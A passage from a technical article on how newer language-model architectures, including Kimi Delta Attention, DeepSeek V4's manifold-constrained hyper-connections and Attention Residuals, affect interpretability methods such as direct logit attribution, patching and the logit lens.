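where $r_i$ is the head's result before $W_O$. Each source still has a weight, but the weight is now a bare dot product. It can be negative, and the weights needn't sum to one, so the proof that some softmax models need an attention sink doesn't apply.

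Kimi Delta Attention adds decay and overwriting:

$$S_i = S_{i-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_i)\,(I - \beta_i k_i k_i^\top) + \beta_i v_i k_i^\top$$

Here $\alpha_i$ holds one decay factor per key coordinate, and $\beta_i$ sets how much the new token replaces what the matrix already returns for that token's key. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that the designers put a lower bound on the decay for stability. In Moonshot's Kimi Linear architecture, three of every four attention layers work this way and the fourth uses softmax attention.

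Unrolling the equation gives each source an exact weight:

$$A_{ij} = \beta_j\, k_j^\top M_{j+1} M_{j+2} \cdots M_i\, q_i, \qquad M_m = \mathrm{diag}(\alpha_m)(I - \beta_m k_m k_m^\top)$$

So an attention pattern still exists, although the model's code never computes it, and a researcher can still split a head's result among the source tokens. But a table of token-to-token scores no longer gives the weights, because each weight now depends on every token between source and destination. Suppose two tokens both have the key (1, 0), with values 5 and 7, and that $\beta = 1$ with no decay. For the query (1, 0), simple linear attention returns 12. Kimi Delta Attention returns 7, because the second token erases the first value before adding its own. The first token's weight falls from 1 to 0, although neither its key nor the query has changed. An induction head of this kind would tend to copy whatever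 followed the most recent match.

A single fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ also no longer describes what the head copies, because Kimi's implementation computes each value with a short convolution over neighbouring tokens and a Swish function, and later normalizes and gates the result.

### Attention without position embeddings

The softmax layers in Kimi Linear have no position embeddings at all. Apart from normalization, their score is the simplest one possible,

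$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

with no position vectors in the stream and no rotation that depends on distance. One QK matrix again describes the head at every distance, which rotary embeddings had made impossible. According to *Attention Residuals*, the team could also extend the model to longer texts without adjusting its attention.

But the model still needs information about word order. The linear layers supply some of this, since their decay favours recent tokens, and the causal mask can supply it too. If a head attends equally to all visible tokens and copies a mark from the first one, it writes 1/10 of that mark at position 10 and 1/100 at position 100, and later layers can use the difference. The model then computes the positional information in the residual stream, so researchers can't separate it from the words by subtracting a known vector. To explain a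 previous-token head in such a layer, they would have to trace its queries and keys back to earlier layers.

### Four streams instead of one

Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, keep several residual streams at each position. Stack the $n$ streams as the rows of a matrix $X_l$. Counting attention and MLP layers separately, layer $l$ computes

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, f_l, \qquad f_l = F_l(A_l X_l)$$

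The $n$ numbers in $A_l$ combine the streams into one input of normal width, and the $n$ numbers in $C_l$ set how much of the output $f_l$ each stream receives. The $n \times n$ matrix $B_l$ mixes the streams with each other. The model computes all three separately for each token. With $n = 1$ and every factor equal to 1, the design reduces to the ordinary residual stream.

In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that the product of the mixing matrices over many layers could amplify a signal by a factor of nearly 3,000 in a 27-billion-parameter model, which made training unstable. Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), makes every entry of $B_l$ non-negative and every row and column sum to 1. The model approximates this by exponentiating a matrix of raw scores and then rescaling its columns and rows 20 times. This reduced the largest amplification to a factor of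 about 1.6. With four streams, the model's loss was 0.021 lower than with an ordinary residual connection, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 59.0 to 63.4. Training took 6.7% longer.

DeepSeek V4 uses this design. Each stream has 4,096 numbers in V4-Flash and 7,168 in the larger V4-Pro, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures.

Most of the residual-stream algebra carries over, because $A$, $B$ and $C$ only combine whole streams and never mix the coordinates within one. Unrolling the update shows that an earlier layer $l$ contributes

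$$\rho_{l \to m}\, f_l, \qquad \rho_{l \to m} = A_m B_{m-1} \cdots B_{l+1} C_l$$

to the input of layer $m$. The factor $\rho$ is a single number. Direct logit attribution therefore still works, with each contribution multiplied by its own factor, and so do virtual weights. The rotation argument survives too, provided that one applies the same rotation to every stream and to the weights that compute $A$, $B$ and $C$. Because mHC also keeps $A$ and $C$ non-negative, a contribution can shrink on its way to a later layer but can't change sign.

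For example, suppose a head writes only to the first of two streams. A mixer then keeps 90% of each stream in place and moves 10% to the other, which leaves 0.9 of the head's output in the first stream and 0.1 in the second. If a later MLP layer takes as input 0.2 times the first stream plus 0.8 times the second, it receives the head's output scaled by 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. An unembedding that takes the sum of the streams would still receive the head's output in full, because a mixer whose columns each sum to 1 preserves every contribution to that sum.

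The weights alone no longer determine how strongly two layers connect, because $\rho$ varies from token to token. A researcher has to record $\rho$ on each prompt and hold it fixed, as with the normalization scale. Using the logit lens at an intermediate layer also requires choosing how to combine four vectors, and there is no single correct way to do so.

### How DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses its streams

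Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, measured these factors at all 86 attention and MLP layers of V4-Flash. If a layer takes a share $p_s$ of its input weight from stream $s$, its effective number of streams is the participation ratio, which for shares simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{\sum_s p_s^2}$$

Shares of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05 give 1.87. The average was 2.0 for inputs and 1.8 for outputs. At a typical layer, most tokens in a text shared the same dominant stream, but that stream changed with depth. Streams 0 and 1 dominated most inputs in the first half of the model, and streams 2 and 3 in the second half.

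Two streams are not always enough, because small weights can evidently carry something the model needs for some tasks. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the three largest weights for each token, perplexity rose by at most 2.7%. Keeping only two raised it by 12–14%, and keeping only two output weights per token lowered the score on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from 95.8% to 58.2%.

The streams exchange little information after the middle of the network. Replacing the mixers in layers 22 to 42 with the identity matrix raised perplexity by only 1.9%, compared with 41% for the earlier layers. Even in the early mixers, dependence on the token matters little, since fixing each one at its average raised perplexity by only 0.2%. Interpretability work could therefore treat the $B$ matrices as constants with little error. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether the input and output weights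 can also be held constant.

In smaller models, by contrast, *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* reports that both the signal and the interpretable features gather in one dominant stream, so the model works much like one with a single stream. Initializing the streams differently reduced this effect and improved performance. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams on different objectives, which could make their roles easier to identify.

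### Ablations, heads and lenses in multi-stream models

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained an open 781-million-parameter mHC model and tested whether its streams can replace one another. They set two streams to zero at a given layer, restored one, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions disappeared. When they zeroed streams 0 and 2, restoring either one removed 75–81% of the damage, which they interpret as redundancy. When they zeroed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 removed 82% and restoring stream 1 removed only 67%.

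These percentages are weaker evidence of redundancy than they appear. The damage measure, KL divergence, grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If two streams shift the logits equally and in the same direction, restoring one halves the shift and removes 75% of the divergence, even if the streams hold different information. This is only a rough guide because zeroing a whole stream isn't a small change, but full redundancy should give a figure close to 100%.

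Peng and colleagues also say that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't transfer directly. This claim is too pessimistic about methods based on the linear algebra, which need only the factor $\rho$. It is fairer for methods that decode or replace the stream as one vector.

An independent researcher trained three models of about the same size, two with versions of mHC and one with an ordinary residual stream, and posted the results online. Induction heads kept their usual attention pattern but appeared in earlier layers. The previous-token heads in the mHC model concentrated on a few tokens, like heads with an attention sink, instead of attending one position back.

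However, the researcher identified these previous-token heads by how much removing them hurt the model's ability to choose between "Mary" and "John" in one sentence. Most of the heads that GPT-2 small uses for that task don't attend to the previous token. The heads in the mHC model may therefore have a different function, which would make their attention pattern unsurprising. Repeating the test on random tokens, where only the previous position matters, would help settle whether they do.

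The same researcher applied the logit lens to each stream separately. At the last layer, three of the mHC model's four streams gave the same top token on the test prompt, while the streams of the other multi-stream model gave different ones. The two models differ only in how they enforce the constraint on $B$, so findings about one version may not hold for another.

A Hugging Face page for *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* hosts Jacobian lenses fitted to the full-sized model on 25 prompts. One version uses ordinary gradients. Another treats the stream weights and the router's choices as constants, among other changes, so it omits any effect an activation has by changing how the streams mix or which experts run. Researchers would still need interventions to check whether the model uses what these lenses display.

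### Simpler designs with several streams

Other companies have adopted parts of the design. Zhao and colleagues list Tencent's Hy4-preview, which has four streams but fixes the mixer at the identity matrix, so each stream is again a running sum, with a weight on every term.

Raschka, in *gated residuals*, explains that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has four streams and no mixing matrix. It adds each layer's output to every stream with a separate scalar weight. According to Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, its input gates act on single coordinates:

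$$\text{input}_l = \sum_s g_{l,s} \odot x_{l,s}$$

The rotation argument does not hold for this model, because the gate scales each coordinate of the residual stream separately. This gives the stream a privileged basis, so single coordinates may carry meaning.

### Attention Residuals

The Kimi Team's design drops the running sum. An ordinary residual stream grows with depth, so later layers have to write larger and larger outputs to have any influence. Attention Residuals instead store every layer's output separately and give each layer its own weighted average of them:

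$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i \to l} = \frac{e^{w_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} e^{w_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)}}$$

Here $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and $w_l$ is a vector that layer $l$ learns. This is attention over depth instead of over positions. The query $w_l$ is the same for every token, but the attention weights still vary between tokens because the layer outputs do.

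The three vectors in the "Paris" example are (1, 0) for the embedding, (0.5, 1) for the head and (−0.5, 2) for the MLP. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the unembedding receives (0, 1.4), so "Paris" leads by 1.4. The embedding contributes −0.2 to this lead, the head 0.1 and the MLP 1.5. These contributions sum to the full lead, so direct logit attribution remains exact for the recorded weights. Virtual weights between two layers are multiplied by $\alpha_{i \to l}$, and the rotation argument still holds if one also rotates $w_l$.

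But a layer's output no longer stays in a stream until another layer cancels it. A later layer can give the output almost no weight, and the layer after that can still use it. An edit also has to specify whether it changes $h_l$ or $v_i$. Changing $h_l$ affects only the input to layer $l$, whereas changing $v_i$ affects every later layer and also changes the weights.

Storing every output takes a lot of memory in large models, so the Kimi Team also proposed a block version. It adds up the outputs within each group of layers as usual and applies the weights only to the group totals. The 48-billion-parameter model has 54 layers in groups of six, which gives nine totals plus the embedding. Without the block version, a model would need about 25% more training compute to reach the same loss. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a similar design with groups of eight layers, which lowered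 the loss by about 0.017 in tests on smaller models. Qin and colleagues report that Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals at trillion-parameter scale.

Qin and colleagues' own extension departs further from the GPT-2 design by blending each stored output with those of up to 11 preceding tokens before applying the weights. Attention heads would then no longer be the only way for information to move between positions, so a complete path expansion would need terms for this second route.

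### Readable weights or a single bottleneck

Attention Residuals could help interpretability because the model computes how much each layer takes from each earlier one. In GPT-2, every earlier output is added with a weight of 1, and researchers have to work out from the matrices which ones matter. The Kimi Team plotted the average weights in a 16-block model. Most layers relied mainly on the output just before them, but attention layers drew on a wider range than MLP layers, and the embedding kept some weight throughout. A few layers drew on much earlier outputs, which suggests connections that researchers could test.

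Like attention maps, these plots don't show the length of the vectors that the weights multiply. Averaging over tokens also hides how the weights vary with the input. Replacing the computed weights with fixed ones raised the loss from 1.737 to 1.749, compared with 1.766 for the plain sum. About two fifths of the improvement over the plain sum therefore depended on weights that vary with the input.

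A reader also learns little from the weights unless they are uneven. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) found that the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in the deep layers of a 28-layer model when the model applied the weights to running sums, which become more alike with depth. With separate outputs, as in the Kimi Team's equation, the largest weights stayed at about 0.6.

The case against is that GPT-2's residual stream is a bottleneck. Halfway through the model, everything that the later layers will take from the earlier ones at a position is in one vector of 768 numbers. A researcher can decode that vector, train a sparse autoencoder on it or replace it, and know that nothing has bypassed it. The newer designs weaken this guarantee to different degrees:

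| Design | What later layers can access at a position | Factor on an earlier output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (GPT-2) | One vector | 1 |
| mHC (DeepSeek V4) | Four vectors | One number, varies by token |
| Gated streams (Qwen3.8-Flash-Next) | Four vectors | One number per coordinate |
| Attention Residuals, full | The embedding and every earlier output | One number, and all of them sum to 1 |
| Attention Residuals, block | The embedding, the group totals and the current partial sum | One number per group |

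The change makes attribution only slightly harder, because the extra factors are easy to record. It causes more difficulty for patching, steering and lenses. A patch that replaces only one of ten stored vectors can appear to have no effect because another vector still holds the same information. Backup heads already cause this problem in GPT-2. On balance, the bottleneck seems more useful than the weights, because it lets researchers test what passes between layers, while the weights show only which layers connect. Experiments on matched models could overturn this judgement if they showed that the weights predict the effects of interventions well.

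It may be possible to keep the plain sum and still let each layer retrieve earlier outputs. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate memory matrix for this retrieval. At 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, its models had lower perplexity than versions with mHC or Attention Residuals. A researcher could still expand the sum exactly, but a patch meant to replace everything a later layer can access would have to include the memory.

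### What is public about closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish full descriptions of the blocks in their leading models. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes it as a Transformer but doesn't give its size or further details of its architecture. Google has said that some earlier Gemini models were mixture-of-experts transformers, but hasn't said how many experts each layer had.

In its interpretability papers, Anthropic treats Claude 3.5 Haiku as having MLP layers and Sonnet 4.5 as having a single residual stream. It gives Sonnet's depth on a scale of 0 to 100, which doesn't show how many layers the model has. The papers don't establish whether newer Claude models use several streams or weighted connections over depth.

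*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* used a public interface to recover the width of several OpenAI models and, for some, the final output matrix up to a change of basis. The method doesn't reveal how the blocks are laid out. OpenAI and Google also release open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma, which researchers can inspect in full, but the companies' closed models may be designed differently.
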